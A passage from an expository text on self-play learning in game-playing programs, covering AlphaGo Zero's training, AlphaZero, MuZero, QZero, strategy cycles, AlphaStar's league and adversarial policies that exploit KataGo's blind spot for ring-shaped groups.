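5. Other processors meanwhile draw random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. They adjust θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network goes on to play new games.

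A game of 200 moves therefore provides 200 different sets of search probabilities but only one result, repeated 200 times. AlphaGo's team had kept one position per game so that the value network would not memorise results. AlphaGo Zero kept them all, which was probably safe because new games kept arriving and the same network also had to predict π. This seems to work only with enough new games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt the method at Facebook and found that training suffered when they generated far fewer than ten new games for each batch, probably because the network overfitted.

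### The loss for one position

Each training step reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, cross-entropy, is small when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most. It is the negative sum, over all moves, of π times the natural logarithm of p. The third term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting, and its weight c is only 0.0001.

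Suppose a position has three legal moves, the network estimates v = 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win.

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Search probability π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 200 | 0.125 |

The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is

−(0.625 ln 0.2 + 0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.125 ln 0.3) = 1.33

The policy term can't reach zero, because the search divided its visits among three moves. The term's minimum is 0.90, which it reaches when p equals π. A training step moves the network towards that minimum by raising the score behind move A in proportion to 0.625 − 0.2 = 0.425, and lowering the scores behind B and C in proportion to 0.25 and 0.175.

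If the player had lost, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21, but the policy term would still have been 1.33. The network therefore learns to play A more often whether the player wins or loses. Under REINFORCE, the result would have determined whether A became more or less likely. AlphaGo Zero uses the result only to train v, which affects the policy through later searches. This reduces the credit assignment problem, because the policy learns from a comparison of moves within each position and doesn't need thousands of noisy results to show which move is better.

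Small differences in value can greatly change how often the search visits each move. At each step the search follows the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus, so these sums stay roughly equal among the moves it keeps visiting. Tian and colleagues set the constant in the bonus to 1.5, which gives bonuses of 0.012 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.090 for C at the end of this search. A's average value must then be about 0.06 higher than B's, a difference of about three percentage points in the chance of winning. This difference was enough to raise A's probability from 20% to 62.5%.

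### Where the knowledge comes from

AlphaGo Zero has no teacher to supply good moves, so every useful correction has to come from the rules of Go. Some of these corrections come from the scores of finished games. Near the end of a game, most of the board is full and few moves remain, so similar positions usually have the same winner, and the network can learn to predict it from relatively few games. Almost anything can happen after an opening position in a random game, so the result is weak evidence of how good that position was.

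The search also uses the rules of the game. When a simulation reaches a finished board, the program uses the actual result in place of v. This happens often late in the game, so the search can find winning moves even with an untrained network. At the start of the game, 1,600 simulations spread over 362 moves give each move about four, and the search relies almost entirely on the network's random estimates.

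Once v is fairly accurate for late positions, searches from slightly earlier positions can use it to find better moves. This improves the games, and their results become better evidence about earlier positions, so the network can learn to judge those too. The information doesn't have to travel back one move at a time, as it did in the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, because each search looks several moves ahead and every position also receives the final result directly.

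Silver and colleagues describe this as policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and improving it with those estimates. Search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search provide the estimates. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that in AlphaZero, a later version of the program, search makes new games slightly better than the stored games they gradually replace.

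West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, tested whether early moves are poor training material at the start of training. They trained small programs of this type on Reversi and on a modified version of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which players race their kings across the board. One program learned from whole games from the start. The other began with only the last 10% of each Racing Kings game, or the last 25% of each Reversi game, and gradually included more. It played the earlier moves at random, without searching.

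The program that started with endings improved faster at first, partly because it skipped searches. It also did better after the same number of training steps. After the same number of games, the two programs did about equally well even though the endings-first program had discarded many of its positions, so those positions probably contained little information. The advantage later disappeared, and in Racing Kings this happened before either program had stopped improving. West and colleagues had chosen the schedule partly by guesswork and thought it was too slow or too abrupt in places.

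The evidence from full-size Go is weaker. Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to learn the endgame first and the opening last. They measured how often its preferred moves matched those of an earlier, very strong version of the program. Moves 1–60 did lag, but the team traced much of the lag to some overfitting early in training, and the program learned moves 61–120 and 121–180 at nearly the same rate. Their measurements stopped at move 180, and games played to the end usually last longer, so they may have missed the stage where the effect is strongest. They suggested that the network quickly learns easy positions at every stage of the game, then spends most of its training on hard ones.

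Accuracy also varies between positions at the same stage of the game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a test of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to compare every estimate with the true value. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In one position, the network's policy chose a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss.

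### Keeping the games varied and the data sound

A program that trains on its own games can stop discovering moves. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search won't visit it, and the network will learn to give it even less. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

The noise η sums to 1 across all moves but falls mostly on a few of them. A move with p = 0.001 that receives η = 0.2 gets a starting probability of about 0.051, enough for the search to try it. The search can still abandon the move if it turns out badly.

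*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper on KataGo, describes two drawbacks of the noise. A good move may look bad on its first visit and never get a second. Most of the moves that noise promotes are bad, but their visits still become part of π, so the network learns to copy those moves. KataGo guarantees each move it has tried a minimum number of visits, √(2PN) after N simulations, which is 10 for a move with P = 0.05 after 1,000 simulations. It then removes the extra visits from the training data unless the search found the move worthwhile.

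AlphaGo Zero also varies its openings. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it would play move A in the example 62.5% of the time. After that it always plays the most visited move.

Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and it took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55%. Between equally strong networks, the share of wins in 400 games has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was no better would pass this test only about 2% of the time. Small improvements usually failed too, since a network that would win 52% of games in the long run had about one chance in nine of passing.

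To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost. This is risky because a resignation records a loss based only on the program's own estimate, v, which may be wrong. In 10% of games the program played on instead, which showed how often a side that would have resigned still won. It adjusted the threshold for resigning to keep that share below 5%.

Resignation caused a problem early in ELF OpenGo's training. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, and the stored games became less varied. The resulting wins for White could have led the network to overestimate White's chances even more, but training on equal numbers of wins for Black and White prevented this.

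### What three days of training produced

AlphaGo Zero's first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners often do. By 19 hours its games involved life and death, influence and territory. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some previously unknown variations.

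The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. At 72 hours, the team had the two programs play each other under the same two-hour time limits as the match against Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

Surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although these zigzag chases across the board are among the first things beginners learn. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions and found that it still made mistakes at the end of its training. Searching four times as much reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. They suspected that the network's design made the general rule hard to learn, so the network memorised particular cases. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*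 (2025) adds that programs of this kind have not solved some notoriously difficult problems, including one in the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*.

Other teams have reproduced the main result. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who had no time limit. A later version, trained from scratch on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), won 60% of its games against the early one.

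### The comparison with human games

The match against AlphaGo Lee doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because the two programs also had different networks and searches. For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the KGS games and gave it the same kind of search. This program was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours.

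The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, as these results on professional games show:

| Training | Moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The blocks are groups of layers, so a network with more blocks is deeper. The paper's main text says that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won, but these errors show that the self-play networks predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, although they had not been trained on any.

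Agreement with human players was a poor guide to strength. ELF OpenGo matched about 46% of professional moves early in training, and that figure rose little afterwards, though the program kept getting much stronger.

The experiment compares imitation with the whole self-play loop. The human-trained network learned from about 160,000 games, roughly a thirtieth as many as AlphaGo Zero produced in three days, and it never trained on the results of its own searches. The experiment therefore can't show how well a network would do with millions of human games. But a self-play program can generate as many games as its computers allow, and the games improve as the program does.

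AlphaGo Master started from human games and then trained with nearly the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It also used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and playouts. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 online.

To compare AlphaGo Zero with Master, the team trained a larger version from scratch for about 40 days and 29 million games. It beat Master 89–11. Based on their ratings of 5,185 and 4,858, it would be expected to win about 87% of games. Human games were therefore unnecessary for reaching this level. The match doesn't show that training on human games made Master weaker, because Master also used different inputs and playouts.

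Even after 40 days of training, search made the program much stronger. The network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. That was still close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui using search.

### How much came from the network's design

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in two ways. It was a residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. It also combined the policy and the value in one network. To measure the effect of these changes, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and ran each with the same search.

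The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The combined network predicted moves slightly less well, but its value estimates were more accurate. It also needed less computation, though the team thought it was more important that training on both tasks led the network to learn board features useful for both.

Together these changes added about 1,200 points, while the 40-day program was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The comparison shows that a large part of the victory over AlphaGo Lee depended on the network's design. The difference between the two figures does not measure the contribution of self-play, because all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced, so even the weakest benefited from its training. A better network also generates better games. The test against the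 human-trained network is better evidence for self-play because both networks had the same design.

### What the designers still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human moves or advice about strategy, but its designers gave it the complete rules of Go as well as the result of each game. It used the rules to list legal moves, work out the position after each one and score finished boards. The designers chose Tromp-Taylor scoring and a limit of 722 moves so that every game would have a clear result.

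The program also used the board's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning, so each training position could appear in eight forms. The designers arranged the input as a 19×19 grid and used convolutional layers, which suit Go because its rules are the same across the board and captures depend on neighbouring points. They also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run.

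AlphaGo Zero lacked the ban on filling one's own eyes that every previous Go program had used, so it had to learn to avoid such moves from the results of its games.

### AlphaZero and other games

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which removed several features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) can end in draws, so AlphaZero predicts the expected outcome, counting a draw as 0. It does not use symmetry, because pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. It also drops the test that required a new network to win 55% of its games against the current best, and always plays with the latest network.

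The team used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games. One exception was the noise, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game, according to an earlier account of the program, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The version described there ran 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero.

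| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | Won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that combined minimax search with evaluations refined by experts. The short training times are misleading because 5,000 TPUs played the training games. The chess program played 44 million games in nine hours, which would have taken a single TPU about five years.

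AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Its tree search averages many evaluations, so the network's mistakes tend to cancel out. Minimax passes on the most extreme evaluation it finds, so one large mistake by the network can decide the move.

Without the 55% test, self-play doesn't have to wait for evaluation games. Tian and colleagues trained two small Go networks for 12 hours each, one by AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one by AlphaZero's, and the network trained by AlphaZero's procedure won 100–0. They attributed this to the same machines being able to play more games. But their main program, which also had no test, varied considerably in strength from one version to the next. KataGo kept a test but lowered the bar to 100 wins in 200 games.

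### Getting more from each game

This method took so much computation that researchers looked for better ways to use it. Wu points out that the value has "only one noisy binary result per entire game" to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games, but the policy benefits from long searches because a short search rarely finds anything the network hadn't already suggested.

KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, and records only the fully searched positions for training. With 1,000 simulations for a full search and 200 for a quick one, the average is 400 per move, so the same amount of search produces 2.5 times as many games as a full search on every turn would. KataGo also learns from which player owned each point at the end of the game, uses some inputs specific to Go and includes other improvements. It passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days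 on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about 1.4 GPU-years compared with ELF OpenGo's 74.

Another approach changes where games begin. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes part of AlphaZero's inefficiency to starting every game from the empty board. It describes Go-Exploit, a 2023 method by Trudeau and Bowling that starts some games from stored positions. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of data and became stronger. The best choice may depend on the game, however. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) says that finishing more games may be worthwhile in Go, where games are long, while chess may benefit more from additional searched positions.

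### MuZero and search without the rules

AlphaZero needs the game's rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches using a model it learns instead. The model has three parts. The first converts the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the policy and value from a hidden state.

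In training, the program takes a stored position and runs the model forward through the next five moves played in the game. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with the search probabilities, rewards and results from that game. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise a finished game. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules for any of these after its first move. It can continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value. MuZero's search therefore uses exact game results only through the network's training, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search could also use the score of any finished board it found.

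MuZero still needs the real game to provide the legal moves in the current position, carry out the chosen move and provide the final result. It became slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go while using a smaller network for each evaluation. Its learned model worked as well as the real rules in searches of up to ten seconds, although its training searches had taken about 0.1 seconds.

Because MuZero predicts rewards as well as final outcomes, the same method works in games with a running score. In Atari games, it learned from the points scored over the next several steps plus an estimate of the points that would follow. It beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 games. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because the learned model was less accurate.

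### QZero and self-play without search

QZero, a program that Liu and Wang trained without search, has a single network, which estimates the value Q of every move in a position. The program picks its move at random, with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α is 0.081. A move whose value is 0.1 higher than another's is about 3.4 times as likely to be played. Since a win and a loss differ by more than 10 on QZero's scale, a gap of 0.1 amounts to roughly one percentage point in the chance of winning.

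The program stores up to 300 million individual moves and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. For a move that leads from s to s′ and brings reward r, the network adjusts its estimate towards

r − Σ π(a′ | s′) [Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′ | s′)]

The sum is the expected value of the opponent's next move a′, with a small bonus for keeping play varied. It is subtracted because Go is zero-sum. If the move ends the game, only r remains. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, so the result must reach earlier moves through the network's own estimates.

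Training failed in the first three attempts. The network's outputs all collapsed to the same value while its training error stayed low, similar to the empty agreement Samuel had feared in his checkers program. Liu and Wang then added an opening stage that trained every move directly on the final result, +5 or −5. With this stage, training got started in all three attempts, and the program could then switch to learning from its own estimates.

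QZero trained for five months on seven GPUs, one for playing games and six for learning. It reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000–2,100 Elo. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated 3,055.

QZero also learned from slightly more than wins and losses. Its reward grew with the margin, from about 5.4 for a half-point win to 8.4 for a win by 49.5 points, to encourage it to keep competing after the result was clear.

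QZero trained on seven GPUs for five months, or about 2.9 GPU-years. That is twice as much as KataGo used to become far stronger, although the two programs used different GPUs and KataGo had more help from its designers. QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, and they did not settle whether search or direct learning uses computation more efficiently. Their result shows that a program can learn to play Go well from self-play without search, but the strongest evidence for learning from wins and losses alone still comes from programs that search before every training move.

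## Why the learner's own copies make useful opponents, and when they fail

AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of the right strength, because it played against itself. The Elo formula and a standard formula from information theory show how much this helps. Neither shows that a program that keeps beating its earlier versions is learning to beat other opponents.

### What one result can reveal

If a player has probability p of winning, the result of the game carries on average

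H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. This quantity, the binary entropy, is an upper limit on what the result can reveal about anything, including which moves were good. A result that was certain beforehand reveals nothing.

Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, the Elo formula gives p = 1/(1 + 10) = 0.091, so the entropy is 0.091 × 3.46 + 0.909 × 0.14, or about 0.44 bits. Suppose a change to a program adds 10 rating points, and its designers measure the improvement by playing the old and new versions against the same opponent. The table's last column gives the number of games each version must play for the expected improvement to equal two standard errors.

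| Opponent's rating advantage | Learner's chance of winning | Bits per game | Games to detect a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 9,700 |
| 200 | 24% | 0.80 | 13,000 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 0.44 | 28,500 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 240,000 |

Ten extra rating points raise a player's chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points against an equal opponent, but by only 0.06 against one 800 points stronger. The gain is about as small against an opponent 800 points weaker.

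As Pollack and Blair found in backgammon, a fixed opponent suits a learner for only part of its training. If the learner gains 500 Elo points, a fixed opponent that was once its equal loses 95% of their games, while a current copy of the learner is still an even match. Every decisive game between copies also gives one of them a win, so the reward never disappears. Draws reduce the benefit. If two copies draw nine games in ten and split the rest evenly, each result carries 0.57 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if they never drew.

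But a player has a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent whether both are beginners or both are champions, so judging whether a program plays well requires other evidence.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Game theory has a precise standard for playing well against everyone. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A strategy here means a complete plan for the game, including any random choices. For two-player zero-sum games, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

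max_p min_q E[z] = min_q max_p E[z] = V

where p is one player's strategy, q is the opponent's, and V is the value of the game. The left side is the best average outcome a player can secure when the opponent knows the strategy and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest average to which the opponent can hold that player. If the players swap colours after each game, V is 0, so an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who has studied it closely.

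The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with probability one third. On average it breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. An equilibrium strategy therefore protects a player from losing on average but may not exploit a weak opponent. In Go, both players see the whole board, so random choices are unnecessary and it is enough to always play a move that is best under v∗.

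Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this standard. It is the average outcome that the best possible reply achieves against the strategy, minus V. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and an equilibrium strategy has 0. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a full-size Go program, but any opponent that regularly beats the program sets a lower bound on its exploitability.

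Every strategy breaks even against an exact copy of itself, so a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors scores 50% in self-play, just as an equilibrium strategy does. Training is a harder test because it searches for changes that would beat the current copy. If no change can beat that copy, the program has reached an equilibrium, but it may instead keep finding such changes forever.

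### Beating every predecessor and getting nowhere

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to always play paper. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, and every game is scored correctly, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

A rating based on these matches would keep rising. In a milder case, three styles of play form the same circle, but each wins only 76% of games against the style before it. In the Elo formula, a 76% win rate corresponds to a 200-point lead. If designers rate each version only against the one before it, version 31 will be rated 6,000 points above version 1. The formula then predicts that version 1 would win about one game in 10¹⁵ against version 31, although the two play identically and would split their games evenly.

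The error comes from giving each player a single number. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, the Elo formula adds the two rating leads and predicts that A will beat C in 91% of games. But in a cycle, A usually loses to C. Letting all three styles play each other would correct the inflation and give them equal ratings, but those ratings wouldn't show that each style usually loses to one of the others.

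Real training can produce both general improvement and tricks that work only against recent versions of the program, and both can raise a rating measured against its past versions. Games against outside opponents, such as the human matches in AlphaGo Zero's ratings, help separate the two.

### Training against the whole past

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

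In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock answers with paper, as before. The history is now one rock and one paper. Against that mixture, paper wins one game and draws the other, while scissors wins one and loses one, so the learner plays paper again. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the learner switches at every such tie, its first 15 moves are four rocks, five papers and six scissors. The best reply to this mixture gains an average of only 1/15 per game. After 150 moves the counts are 49, 50 and 51, and the best reply gains 1/150.

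The learner's latest move still cycles, and an opponent who knew it could win every time. Only the mixture of its past strategies becomes safe, so a program that uses this method has to keep those strategies and choose among them at random, or train a network to play like their average. Finding a best reply in a large game also takes a long training run, and fictitious play requires one at every step.

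Most large projects approximate this with less computation by drawing some of the opponents from a pool of saved versions. AlphaGo's self-play policy trained against such a pool, and OpenAI Five played about a fifth of its games against past versions. A poker program described in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) also trains against opponents designed to be weak, such as players who are always too aggressive or too cautious. Past versions of a good player may never make those mistakes, so the program would otherwise get little practice at punishing them.

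### How cyclic real games are

Self-play could not have produced AlphaGo Zero if Go were purely cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. A learner may cycle between strategies for some time at middling skill, but the cycles shrink as it improves.

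The proof that the wide middle exists starts with two players who can each make choices early in a game that don't yet decide who wins. Each uses those choices as a code to identify its strategy to the other. Both then look up their pair of strategies in an agreed table, and the player listed as the loser deliberately loses. With n bits of early choices, the players can tell 2ⁿ strategies apart, so the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among them, including a cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

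No serious player would use these strategies, since they involve losing on purpose. The proof shows that huge cycles exist in Go, but not that a program trying to win will encounter them. The narrowing towards the top is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues support with tests on samples of strategies from nine games.

The same paper explains why pools help. Suppose strategies fall into layers, where everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. A learner that only has to beat one opponent, say paper, can switch to scissors and stay in the same layer. If the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, a new strategy that beats all three has to come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this method keeps making progress if the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. For Go, a pool covering every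 strategy in the wide middle layers would be impossibly large, so in practice the choice of opponents matters as well as their number.

### AlphaStar's human games and league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, while seeing only part of the map. Its strategies form well-known cycles. For example, an early attack can beat a player who has invested everything in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the economic player can outgrow the defensive one.

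In January 2019 an early version of Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II against two of the world's best players. DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (October 2019) that a later version had reached the top league of human players in the full game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that cycles and a lack of variety were obstacles for ordinary self-play.

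The lack of variety comes from the size of the game. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts for thousands of steps. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. It would have to make a long series of correct choices by chance before aircraft helped it win. A copy with the same habit wouldn't use aircraft well either, so the program would never learn what they can do by playing against it.

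The team used human games to keep such strategies in play. AlphaStar began by imitating human players. During reinforcement learning, it also paid a penalty for departing from the imitating policy, and in some games it received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player had constructed buildings. The team measured the effect of each step in a smaller experiment:

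| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1540 |

Self-play without human games did worse than the game's built-in Very Easy opponent, a scripted player rated 418 on a scale where a program that does nothing is rated 0. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points until the team also kept the program close to human play.

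The experiment used one map, one of the game's three races and a shortened training run, and it left out the full system's specialised opponents. Plain self-play failed within that amount of training, but the result doesn't rule out that a much longer run, or a full league without human games, could have succeeded.

To deal with cycles, the team trained a league of programs with different jobs. The main agents tried to beat everyone. They played partly against themselves and partly against saved players, and they more often met the saved players that beat them more often. If three saved players beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, the agent would meet them in the ratio 6:3:1. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters trained against all the saved players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The exploiters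 didn't have to be good all-round players, and the team regularly reset them to the imitating policy so they would find new tricks.

In the smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

The team also compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agents. Besides each program's Elo rating, they recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

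| Opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The program trained by pure self-play was rated only 21 Elo points below the one trained with the mixture, a gap that predicts a 53% win rate for the stronger program. But on average, the pure self-play program lost more than half its games to at least one of its earlier versions, while the mixture program beat even its most difficult earlier version 71% of the time. The Elo ratings barely reflected this forgetting. Training only against earlier versions prevented the forgetting but slowed learning, perhaps because many of those versions were too weak to teach the program much.

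The full league trained for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official servers, compared with 84% for the imitating policy alone. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the equilibrium among all the saved players consisted mostly of recent ones, so the main agents had probably not been cycling through the same strategies. However, AlphaStar's human opponents played under normal matchmaking and didn't know who they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

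### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Other researchers did run that kind of test on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. The adversary used a search like AlphaGo Zero's, except that it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

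An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo, so the team first trained the adversary against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate was high enough. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method uses more than the final result.

The first adversary exploited how Tromp-Taylor scoring counts dead stones. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as though the area were already safe, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

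This weakness could look like a technicality of the scoring rules, so the team trained another adversary against the corrected program. It learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones in the middle of an ordinary fight. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
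| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million simulations takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations has an average outcome of 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is close to the maximum of 1.

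The adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the adversary is not a better Go player than KataGo.

People can use the same attack. A strong Go player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over people. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two stones and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

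In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said he too could now beat the best Go programs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that he advised playing messy, foolish-looking moves until the program collapses, and said this could work even when the program gets a nine-stone handicap. He did not say which version he meant, so his remarks add little to the earlier tests. He also said he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick, but nobody has tested it on AlphaGo.

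Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the claim that play becomes less cyclic as skill increases. Whether it is depends on what "skill" means. The highest point on the spinning top is an equilibrium, and KataGo's exploitability shows that it is far from one, so the claim could still be true of nearly perfect players. But KataGo's rating and its record against people didn't show how far it was from equilibrium, so designers can't assume that a program is past cyclic play because it beats every human.

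### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

In the successful attack, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

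A forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go* quotes a likely explanation from David Wu, KataGo's developer. To decide whether a group is safe, the network may in effect follow its stones in every direction, counting empty points and eyes. This works for a group with ends, but on a ring the same points get counted repeatedly, so a group in serious danger looks very strong. Wu thinks the shortcut works in more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, which leaves little pressure to learn a harder method that handles rings.

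In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later experiments, Wu adds that fights involving rings vary enormously with the ring's size, its eyes and the stones around it. Self-play explores ordinary fights well, but what the network learns from them does not seem to carry over to rings.

Self-play rarely corrects the mistake because both sides share it, as in KnightCap's games against itself. If one copy builds a weak ring, the other plays elsewhere, and the result of the game makes the ring look safe. The random noise in KataGo's search may produce an attacking move, but capturing a ring takes a long series of moves, and the attack looks worthless until nearly the end. So although each game between the copies may provide a full bit of information, almost none of it is about rings.

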